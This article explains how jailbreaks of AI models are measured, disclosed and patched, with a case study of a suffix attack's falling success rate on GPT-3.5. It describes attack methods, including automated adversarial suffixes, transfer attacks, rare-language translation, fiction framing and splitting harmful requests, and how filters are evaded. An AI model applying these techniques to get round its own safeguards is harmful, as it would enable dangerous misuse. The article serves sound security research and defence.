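# Jailbreaks and other attacks on AI models that are patched before peer review ends

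## How attacks on deployed models are measured, reported and patched

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer has tried to make it refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks, measure how often they work, usually tell the developer, and then write a paper. Most models that people use run on a company's servers, and the company can change the model or the filters around it within days, while peer review takes months. A paper can therefore report a success rate that was accurate when measured but that no one, including the reviewers, can reproduce by the time it is published.

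### Refusals and the ways round them

A large language model is first trained on a very large body of text, and after this training alone it will often comply with requests for help with a crime. Developers then add safety training, which uses human or AI judgements of which answers are better to teach the model to decline certain categories of request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that models are vulnerable partly because safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than the first round of training, which leaves them with abilities that their refusals don't cover.

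Many developers also run safety classifiers, separate models that check requests or responses and block those they flag. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes classifiers that check the user's input, the model's output and the activity inside the model, so that a harmful request has to get past several systems. An outside tester cannot always tell which system stopped a request. The developer can change a classifier without changing the model.

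People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Some were universal jailbreaks, which worked across a wide range of forbidden requests; CNAS gives the example of a prompt from the first months of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any question. Writing prompts by hand is slow, and by the time Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark of attacks and defences, most research had moved to automated methods. In some, a second language model writes and revises the prompts. In others, a search program finds an adversarial suffix, which is text, often gibberish to a human reader, that the attacker adds to a request to make the model comply. The search usually needs access to the model's parameters or its word probabilities, so researchers often run it on a model they can download and then try the result on a commercial one, which is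 called a transfer attack. The best-known suffix attack, from 2023, worked this way.

Data-extraction attacks aim instead to make the model disclose information, such as passages from its training data, personal details or the operator's hidden instructions. A researcher can often confirm success by comparing the output with a known original. Jailbreaks have no original to compare against, so someone has to judge whether the model's answer was bad enough to count as a success.

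### What a success rate counts

An attack's success rate is the share of tested requests on which it succeeds, so an attack that works on 30 of 50 requests has a success rate of 60%. A judge, which can be a rule, a person or a model, decides whether each response counts as a success. Chao and colleagues define jailbreaking a model as finding an input whose response the judge accepts as fulfilling a harmful goal, so the same response may not count as a jailbreak if the judge changes.

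A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on how many attempts are made at each request, so a lower rate in a later test does not necessarily mean that the developer has patched the model. Suppose a team tests a jailbreak on a hosted model in March, using 100 harmful requests. It tries each request ten times, counts the request as a success if any attempt works, and reports a success rate of 80%. In September a reviewer tries the jailbreak once on each of 100 requests, and it works on 15. If every attempt has a 15% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in ten works is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so an unchanged model could have produced both results.

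Suppose the reviewer now makes ten attempts too, and still succeeds on only 15 requests. The lower count could come from a patch or from a difference in how the two tests were run. The team may have counted every answer without an apology as a success, while the reviewer read the answers. The team may have withheld its requests, so the reviewer had to write new and perhaps harder ones. Or the team may have used the developer's programming interface while the reviewer used the chat app, which can run a different version of the model. The gap between March and September is evidence about a patch only if both reports state the model, the date, the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, and everything except the date matches.

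Published comparisons have been wrong by similar margins. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on the same model. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, 392 attempts have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition can even succeed without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to the small model Llama 2-7B 100 times each, and half the requests got at least one response that a fairly strict judge counted as a success. A paper that allows its attack many attempts should test the unaltered requests just as many times.

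An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how responses are judged than on which attack is used. Nguyen and colleagues also ran eight jailbreaks on three small models. One of them translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. A keyword rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success put this attack's successes at 144 of 150 cases. A model that scored how specific and convincing the responses were put them at 4 of 150. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The gap may not be this large on large commercial models, but a keyword rule will make the same kind of mistake on any model that gives irrelevant answers.

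Chao and colleagues checked six judges against the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Agreement ranged from 56.0% for a keyword rule to 90.7% for Llama-3-70B, a model that anyone can download. GPT-4 did almost as well, at 90.3%, but the team decided against it partly because OpenAI could change it between tests, just as a company can change the target model.

High accuracy is not enough either. If an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, the rate that a judge will report on average is

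(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two models each comply with half the requests, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first model and mostly misses on the second. Similarly, if an update changes the style of a model's answers, its measured rate may change even though it complies as often as before.

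Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts on political activity from a published test set, all of which were supposed to breach OpenAI's policy. They found that one clearly did, seven were borderline, and a model could answer the other two without breaking any rule.

### Three kinds of test target

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. A researcher who runs one on their own machine controls the parameters, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the settings that govern how the model picks each word. If they record all of these, a reviewer can repeat an attack on the same system years later.

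Researchers can be less sure that an open-weight model will stay the same if they rent it from a hosting company instead of running their own copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted endpoints for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint a very short prompt and compared the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them at endpoints serving open-weight models. Their test can't distinguish a new version of the model from a compressed copy or a change of hardware, so some of the changes may not have affected safety. It would also probably miss a new classifier that acts only on harmful requests. Still, hosted copies of open-weight models can change, so researchers should say which copy they attacked.

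A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the developer offers under a fixed name. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping the weights (the parameters) behind each model ID constant for as long as the ID exists, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. These are among the parts a developer can change fastest in response to a jailbreak. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of fairness audits that ran into the same problem, Facchini (2026) reports that Anthropic brought its model Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A researcher who tested Fable 5 in early June and again in July would have tested two different systems under the same name.

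Some model names look fixed but can point to different versions over time. Anthropic's short names for its older models point to the most recent dated version. Since 8 October 2026, Google has answered requests for gemini-3.7-flash with gemini-3.8-flash. Facchini found this redirect in a changelog; nothing in the model's responses revealed it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, counted ten documented releases behind DeepSeek's name deepseek-chat over nineteen months.

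Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists models with their shutdown dates, and the providers Facchini examined promised anywhere from no notice to six months. Of four models in Facchini's September 2025 audit, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the service used for the audit. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its pattern of results was significantly different.

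Live chat products are the hardest targets for a researcher to identify exactly. The researcher can note the date and time and keep the full responses, but can rarely tell which system produced them. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run both a chatbot and a programming interface, and none disclosed which model snapshot was behind the chatbot at a given time. The company can also change the system prompt, the classifiers or the rules that decide which model handles a conversation, possibly in the middle of a session. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt; its maker blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Still, attacks on chat products come closest to what ordinary users could do.

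### From discovery to publication

Usually, someone first finds an attack that works on a few requests, then runs it on a larger set to measure its success rate. The model can change even during this testing, so Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days to limit the effect of small updates.

Researchers next report the attack privately to the developer. Wei and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic and left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. Chao and colleagues shared their collection of jailbreaks with leading AI companies before releasing it. The report gives the developer the details of the attack and a reason to act, so a patch is most likely in the following weeks. Researchers who are still running experiments then may mix results from the old and patched systems in the same table.

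The researchers post a preprint, sometimes after an embargo, and submit the paper to a conference or journal. Some skip the private report, and the developer learns of the attack from the preprint. Other companies also learn of the method once it is published and may patch their own models, which the researchers may have tested to see whether the attack transfers. A reviewer who tries the attack months later may see it fail, and if a reviewer asks for an extra experiment, the researchers have to run it on whatever version the developer is serving by then. Developers also release and retire models for reasons unrelated to the paper, so the model may be gone by the time the paper appears.

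Reported attacks are not always patched. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a December item on the small Greek news site iGuRu.gr, a security researcher who described ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July says that a jailbreak still works and that the company does not answer emails. This is one person's account, reported second-hand. If it is accurate, reviewers could still reproduce the finding, but only because the jailbreak remained unpatched, which also left users exposed.

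### Kinds of patch

A patch is any change by the developer that stops a reported attack. The main kinds are these:

- Blocking known text: the developer adds the reported prompt, or a recognisable piece of it, to a filter that rejects matching requests.
- Updating a safety classifier: the developer adjusts the classifier to recognise the attack, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 with a version that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.
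- Training the model further: the developer trains the model to refuse known jailbreaks, an approach that Chao and colleagues consider promising and give as a reason for publishing theirs.
- Removing an interface feature: the developer withdraws something the attack relies on, for instance the word probabilities that guide some automated searches.
- Replacing the model: the developer retires the vulnerable version or redirects its name to a successor.

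CNAS adds two stronger responses: restricting access to users with a verified identity and cutting off public access. Both keep attackers away from the model but don't repair it.

The type of patch affects what later tests can find. Under Anthropic's naming rules, further training produces new weights and therefore a new model ID, so the attack can still work on the old snapshot until Anthropic retires it, unless the company also changes the filters around it. A classifier update can protect the old snapshot immediately. If an attack stops working on such a snapshot, something outside the model has probably changed, and the model itself may be as vulnerable as before.

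Outsiders often have to guess which change a developer made, or whether it made one. Only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined mark safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Chao and colleagues tried a popular hand-written jailbreak that succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the prompt because it was so well known. But the prompt also scored zero on Llama 2, whose downloaded weights no developer can alter remotely, so its failure on OpenAI's models does not by itself show that OpenAI patched anything.

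## Three views of what a patched attack is worth

Researchers disagree about what a jailbreak paper is worth once the developer has patched the attack. Some think one more jailbreak of a commercial model teaches the field little, whether or not it still works. Others think the finding still matters after the prompt stops working, because the patch removes only one example of the underlying weakness. Developers and many professional testers regard the patch as the purpose of the work.

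### One more jailbreak adds little

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rando (2025) complained that jailbreaks had become a new ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which teams competed for years to raise image-recognition scores, often by small amounts.

Rando thinks the early jailbreaks mattered. They showed that changing the wording of a request can get past a model's refusals, and later work showed that a program could find such changes automatically. But many of the papers that followed altered a known method slightly and reported a success rate perhaps 5% higher on models already known to be vulnerable. As Rando points out, people who test defences still use the original suffix search from 2023 rather than its slightly stronger successors.

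Rando holds up research on the buffer overflow as a model for better work. A buffer overflow is a software flaw in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold, and an attacker uses the excess to run code. After an article made the technique famous, the research that mattered introduced fundamentally different ways to exploit the flaw or protections against it. Researchers did not write hundreds of papers that each presented another overflow.

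In the essay, Rando sees very little contribution in slightly changing a jailbreak to get past a developer's patch, because the field already knows that "patches do not fix the underlying vulnerabilities."

By this standard, a paper is still worth writing if it reports breaking a model or defence whose makers say it is robust, provided that the requests clearly violate the policy the model is supposed to enforce. A paper also qualifies if it reports a new kind of weakness, found for instance by interfering with the model's internal activity, rather than a new fictional scenario or a new way of encoding the request. Attacks on new kinds of product qualify too, such as models that accept images or agents that act for a user. The attack doesn't have to keep working in any of these cases. If a company says that its defence stops all jailbreaks and someone gets through, the claim was false that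 day even if the company later patches the defence.

A companion argument concerns measurement. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compared language models with the field's older problem, adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker alters so slightly that a person sees no difference, but that a classifier then mislabels. Researchers could state this problem exactly. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

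f(x + δ) ≠ y, where no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range,

and f is the classifier. Success is a wrong label, and the limit on δ is the same for everyone, so two teams can compare their defences. The attacker can also calculate how each pixel affects the classifier's error and adjust all of them together, which lets a program find strong attacks reliably.

Jailbreaks are less well defined than attacks on image models. No formula defines a harmful answer, and the attacker may send any text. Some inputs produce harmful text but reveal nothing, such as a request to repeat a dangerous passage that the user has just typed in. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so automated search is inefficient, and in early 2025 skilled people were still finding better attacks than programs were. Rando and colleagues agree that silently patching closed models protects users, but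 object that it keeps researchers from tracking whether defences have improved. The image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they warn that another decade of work on a vaguer problem may produce no more.

Rando's essay records several objections from colleagues. One is that authors judge their own work poorly and tend to think their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but thinks guidance still helps people choose projects. Another is that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this too, but replies that the same people could learn as much by working on more promising problems.

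The case for incremental work gets some support from *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which compares how useful ten kinds of jailbreak are to a defender. The researchers gave a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B, demonstrations built from one kind of attack at a time and measured how well it then resisted jailbreaks. Role-play, the category in which Rando asks researchers to stop inventing variations, ranked second in usefulness, although its success rate against the undefended model was zero. Suffixes found by automated search had the highest success rate but ranked seventh in usefulness.

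The experiment covered only ten kinds of attack, so its rank correlation of 0.215 between success and usefulness is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. The experiment also doesn't show that the field needs more role-play papers. Zhou and colleagues point out that a defender who has one attack gains little from a second that exposes the same failure, which is close to Rando's own complaint. Still, the result counts against judging a jailbreak by its success rate, and so against treating a patched attack as worthless because its rate has fallen to zero.

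Rando and colleagues are also more open to ordinary jailbreak papers than the title of Rando's essay suggests. They name two good reasons to study attacks, exposing a real security problem and advancing scientific understanding. They want each paper to state its reason so that reviewers can judge it accordingly. A paper that shows a product giving dangerous help to its users could qualify as security work even if its method is old, and it would then be worth most while the product is still vulnerable.

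### A patch removes the example and leaves the weakness

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) published the best-known suffix attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They told the affected companies beforehand and predicted that some of the exact strings they printed would stop working. They did not expect blocking those strings to solve the problem, and wrote that it was still unclear how to deal with the underlying weakness, "if it is addressable at all".

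Their argument depends on how they found the strings. Each jailbreak written by hand takes work, and the developer can often patch it easily. A search program can produce a virtually unlimited supply, so if a developer blocks one string, the attacker can run the program again to find another. Strings found on open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which suggests that the weakness was not one company's mistake. Part of the finding can also still be checked after any patch, because a reviewer can download the same open-weight models and run the search again.

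Zou and colleagues also noted that ten years of work on image classifiers had not produced a good answer to adversarial examples. They thought the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers studying image classifiers regularly broke newly published defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

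Nasr and colleagues found the same thing with language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When the team used adaptive attacks, which are developed specifically to defeat the defence being tested, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. The team assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a commercial service that combines several defences and watches for misuse.

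They also criticised the common practice of testing new defences on prompts from earlier papers. A defence can block every one of those prompts and still fail against someone who studies how it works. So even for people who think that patches solve little, a published prompt soon loses its value as a test. The method that produced it stays useful, as does the knowledge that a certain kind of model was vulnerable to that method.

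Rando and colleagues report that some researchers dispute the comparison with image classifiers because they think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent. An image classifier has to keep labeling pictures of guacamole "guacamole" while never giving that label to a cat. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the prompt, so a developer might block the answer without understanding the attack. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can divide a harmful request into questions that look innocent individually. They add that detectors that monitor a model's internal activity also looked promising for images until newer attacks defeated them. Their reply gives good reason to doubt that developers can prevent every jailbreak, but a patch that prevents only some of them can still be useful.

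Text may also be harder to attack than images, which would weaken the 2023 argument by Zou and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues, who share their pessimism about defences, describe the existing automated attacks on language models as slow and expensive, and say that expert humans routinely do better. There may in principle be unlimited new strings, but if each one takes real effort to find, blocking the old ones achieves more than Zou and colleagues allowed.

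A harder problem is that outsiders can't tell from a patched attack whether the developer has blocked one string or a whole vulnerability class, a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness. To show that the weakness remains, someone has to break the patched system with a variant of the attack. Rando would give little credit for this follow-up, because its success is predictable. But developers who say they can now block whole classes predict that the variant will fail, and when a system has changed without notice, the follow-up is the only direct evidence of what the patch did.

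### Finding and patching is the purpose

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined and reports them to the companies. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), institute researcher Xander Davies says that the companies try to fix the problems and "actually strengthen their system with us". If a reviewer later fails to reproduce one of these attacks, the reason may be that the company fixed the problem, as the testers intended.

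Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Rapid Response*, starting from the same pessimism. They accepted that no defence had proved invulnerable, that people had publicly broken some of the strongest within hours of release, and that defending language models might prove as disappointing as defending image classifiers had. They concluded that developers should stop trying to build a system that resists everything in advance, and should instead watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class after seeing a few examples. In their tests, this worked better against the kinds of attack already seen than against altered versions.

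How well rapid response works depends on how fast the developer acts and what the attacker wants. A criminal who needs a jailbreak every day for months loses a lot if the developer blocks it in the first week, but someone who needs only one set of instructions loses nothing if the patch comes an hour after they get them. Peng and colleagues say that the value of rapid response depends on how people misuse models, which researchers don't yet know enough about.

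Anthropic relies on repeated patching as one part of a larger system. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. The company expects people to find many minor ones and some harmful ones, and wants to find and fix the major ones before malicious users do. It also uses refusal training and classifiers, and looks for patterns of misuse afterward. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack that gets slightly past them is still unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

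A layered defense can work well even if no single layer is very good. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. Anthropic says that its classifiers make a successful jailbreak "very costly and high-effort", and that the remaining layers limit what an attacker can do with one.

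Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two outside testers, criticise the companies but say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. Google, by contrast, says that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability reporting programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

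If they are right, a finding's value depends heavily on whether the developer acts on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, with evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. That attack may have stayed reproducible for longer than one a more attentive company patched, but it did less good.

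FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, has published evidence that attacks on some models have become expensive. In 2026 it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, less than $300 was enough. Some of the successful attacks combined techniques from public forums and code repositories, and every weakness belonged to a class that other developers already had a defence against. An attack that one company dealt with long ago may therefore still work on a competitor's model, which is a practical reason to keep testing old attacks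 even if researchers learn nothing new about how models fail.

FAR.AI attributes the stronger results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. A comparison of finished products can't separate the effect of patching reported attacks from everything else those companies did. The $14,000 figure also applies only to FAR.AI's own tools, and the organisation warns that a skilled attacker could do better. In February 2026 UK AISI, the institute where Davies works, reported that an automated attack had got past two developers' filters for a few hundred dollars each. But it needed more than 600,000 queries each time, which a company that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

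Attack success rates don't measure how much a patch hinders legitimate users. Anthropic says that the classifier it trained after the Fable 5 report flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If a developer responds to every jailbreak by blocking a little more, each patch makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their disclosure proposals on a comparison with software bugs, but Anthropic notes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

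Rando and colleagues instead object that a system with many hidden and changing layers may protect its users while preventing outsiders from testing it properly. They cite other areas of security where restrictions on researchers led to serious breaches. A developer could reply that it can't leave a dangerous jailbreak open for the sake of reproducibility. That is a good reason not to delay patches, but the developer could still announce its changes or keep an old version available to trusted testers.

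### Where the views part

The groups who hold these views overlap. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the 2023 suffix paper and the 2025 paper with Rando, gave feedback on Rando's essay and later, at Anthropic, worked on the study of 12 broken defences. Matt Fredrikson, who also co-wrote the suffix paper, now runs the company Gray Swan AI. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, more than 15,000 people have competed for prizes there by breaking AI systems. Rando, the suffix authors and Anthropic also agree on the central technical fact that nobody knows how to make a model resist every jailbreak. They disagree about what follows from it, and much of that disagreement depends on five questions.

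An attack's published success rate may fall because the developer blocked the prompts printed in the paper, because the developer made the whole method take more effort, or because a later team used fewer attempts or a stricter judge. Only an increase in the attacker's effort is good evidence that patching works as Anthropic hopes. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, and attributes the gains to engineering investment. Rando also thinks deployed systems have become harder to break, mostly because they are closed products with many components. These explanations are nearly the same. The disagreement is over whether such gains count as progress on the underlying problem, and Rando says the worst case remains unsolved.

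If a developer can block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples, the suffix paper's prediction is too pessimistic, and a report is worth much more than the prompt it contains. If small changes keep getting through, each patch helps only briefly. How well patches cover variants may depend on the attack. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating for one that exploits a fundamental capability and would take a long time to patch.

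**When should researchers disclose an attack?** Waiting makes most sense if a patch will remove the danger. If the weakness will survive the patch, secrecy protects users less, and other developers have more reason to want the details early. Zou and colleagues told the companies and then published their method in full, arguing that any determined team could have discovered it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour a limited embargo between the private report and publication, but object to agreements that forbid researchers to discuss an attack even after the company has fixed it.

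Developers usually grade the severity of the attacks reported to them, often by unpublished rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives developers an incentive to play down findings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for a common scale that covers what an attack lets people do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Such a scale would help a company decide what to patch first. It would be a poor guide to scientific value, because an old trick that works on a powerful model could score higher than an ingenious attack that extracts only harmless answers.

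Following Rando, reviewers would ask whether the paper reveals a new kind of weakness. To test the suffix paper's claim, they would want the method to work on an open-weight model that anyone can run again, or a variant to work on the patched system. For an attack whose main result was a patch, they would need proof that it worked on the stated date. To provide such proof, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers securely store the outputs, timestamps and system identifiers and show them to trusted reviewers in confidence, so that nobody has to publish the attack or take the developer's word for what happened.

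## How far published success rates fell, and why

In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that their suffix attack succeeded on 86.6% of test requests to GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2024 a second team measured 47% on a later version of the model. When that team tested its prompts again in June 2024, the rate was about 5%. Only the second drop is good evidence of a patch, because differences in how the two teams measured success could explain all of the first.

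### The attack and its rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests to search for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open-weight models. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 other harmful requests. They told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing.

The paper's results for commercial models include these rates:

| What the team sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
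|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and one suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| The request and three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Up to four suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked on it. An attacker with only the single suffix in the second row would have succeeded less than half the time on GPT-3.5. Joining suffixes together raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. GPT-4 more often misinterpreted the longer text and replied with a request for clarification, so some attacks failed without a refusal.

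The same paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its overview of results gives 87.9% and 53.6%. Comparing a new measurement with the wrong figure could suggest a change of several points that never happened. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work. The 86.6% is for the automatic attack alone, and someone who also rewords requests by hand could do better with the same suffixes.

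### The rates in 2024

Chao and colleagues ran the suffix attack as one of four attacks in JailbreakBench. They searched for suffixes on Vicuna, this time a separate one for each of their 100 requests, and then tried them on two OpenAI models. The attack succeeded on 47% of requests to the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 and on 4% of requests to the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4.

The team then released its attack prompts, the models' responses and the judge's verdicts so other researchers could check them. According to an appendix, when the team tested the suffix prompts on 5 June 2024, the success rate on the GPT models had dropped to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". GPT-4 had started at 4%, so the drop was on GPT-3.5.

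### From 86.6% to 47%

Almost everything about the measurement changed between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 with suffixes meant to work on any request, and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. In 2024, Chao and colleagues tested a later snapshot with different suffixes and mostly different requests. Their judge, the open-weight model Llama-3-70B, counted a response as a success only if it contained specific harmful content.

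Chao and colleagues also tried only one suffix on each request, while the 2023 team tried up to four, and that difference alone could account for the drop. The 2023 rate with one short suffix was 47.4%, almost the same as the 47% that Chao and colleagues measured. The match is probably partly luck, since the other changes must have had some effect too. But any drop attributed to OpenAI has to be measured from 47.4%, which leaves hardly any drop to explain. The number of suffixes doesn't explain the drop for GPT-4, where a single suffix reached 29.1% in 2023 and 4% in 2024.

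Published success rates for one attack on the small version of Llama 2 range from 3% to 56%, and patches can't explain the difference because Meta can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request and succeeded on 56% of requests. Chao and colleagues did the same and succeeded on 3%. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a shorter search and got 34% with a keyword rule as judge and 18% with a stricter judge.

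Chao and colleagues believe their rates were lower than earlier ones mainly because they chose harder requests and a more conservative judge. Their own breakdown suggests that harder requests were not the main cause. Eighteen of their 100 requests came from the collection Zou and colleagues published. On GPT-3.5 the attack succeeded on 50% of those eighteen and on 47% of the newly written requests. On Llama 2 it succeeded on only one of the eighteen. Eighteen is a small number, though, and they may have picked unusually hard examples from the old collection.

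The system prompt may also have mattered. Chao and colleagues ran Llama 2 with a system prompt instructing it to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. Zou and colleagues used the model's default conversation template but don't say what it contained in their description of the experiment. If it lacked those instructions, their target was easier to attack.

### What the judge contributes

Chao and colleagues measured how often each judge makes each type of error, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of switching judges. The keyword rule agreed with the human experts only 56% of the time. It wrongly counted 64.2% of failures as successes and missed 9.1% of real successes. The corresponding rates for Llama-3-70B were 11.6% and 5.5%.

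Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 20% of requests. The keyword rule would on average report

(0.909 × 0.20) + (0.642 × 0.80) ≈ 70%,

while Llama-3-70B would report

(0.945 × 0.20) + (0.116 × 0.80) ≈ 28%.

Two judges read the same answers, and one put the success rate at 70% while the other put it at 28%. If these figures appeared in successive papers, a reader might wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed more than half of the problem. A third of the 300 examples in the comparison were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When a model properly answers such a request, the keyword rule counts the answer as a jailbreak because the model didn't refuse. The rule would make fewer mistakes of this kind in a test made up only of harmful requests, so the gap between the judges may be smaller there.

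Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gap is still large when all the requests are harmful. In their runs, the suffix attack succeeded in 99 of 150 cases (66%) under the keyword rule and in 40 (27%) under the stricter judge, which scored how specific and convincing each response was. The gap was widest for the attack that translates requests into rare languages, which had a success rate of 96.0% under the keyword rule and 2.7% under the stricter judge.

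Nobody has checked the stricter judge against independent human labels in this setting, so 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate. In the only check, which was informal, one researcher read the responses from the separate experiment with repeated, unaltered requests and counted successes on about 42% of requests, compared with the judge's 50%. For an attack that hides the request in fiction, the judge that was so strict about translations found 56 successes in 150, while a classifier trained on human preferences found none. Changing the judge can therefore raise one attack's rate and lower another's, so no single correction would make old and new results comparable.

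Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses. If an attack gets 50 attempts at each request, and the errors are independent, the judge will report a success on about 39.5% of requests even if the attack never works. Tests that allow many attempts therefore need a more accurate judge.

### From 47% to about 5%

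The drop that Chao and colleagues found in June 2024 is much better evidence of a patch, because the team was testing its own saved prompts on the same requests. With 100 requests, chance could easily move a rate of 47% by ten points in either direction, but not by 42. The team also compared models on its own machines with copies run by a hosting company, and attack success rates differed by at most one to three points.

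The timing also fits. The team shared its prompts with leading AI companies before releasing them for anyone to download, so OpenAI had the exact text and a good reason to act on it.

Because the suffixes often look like gibberish, a company can stop them with a filter that rejects text a language model rates as very improbable. When Chao and colleagues tested such a filter, it cut the suffix attack's success rate from 47% to zero on GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 3% on Vicuna. The filter had no effect on a popular hand-written prompt, which still succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna. If OpenAI used a similar filter in 2024, the suffixes would have stopped working without any change to the model. OpenAI could instead have blocked the released prompts or trained the model on them.

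The appendix's two sentences on the retest don't give enough detail to decide between these possibilities. They give no separate figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and no new results for the other three attacks. If all four attacks had become weaker, OpenAI had probably made the model more cautious in general, but if only the suffixes had stopped working, a block on that kind of text would be more likely. Testing newly generated suffixes would have been even more informative, because it would have shown whether the method still worked, not just the published prompts.

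Even the remaining 5% may not be real successes. In the comparison with human experts, Llama-3-70B wrongly classified 11.6% of the failures as successes. It probably makes fewer mistakes on plain refusals, but a few false positives in 100 responses would be enough to produce the June figure.

### Whether a dated snapshot stays the same

JailbreakBench uses named model snapshots, and its only GPT-3.5 snapshot is from November 2023. The benchmark's design suggests that the June test used this snapshot again. If so, an attack stopped working on a model whose name had not changed. OpenAI may have kept the model's parameters fixed and changed a filter in front of the model.

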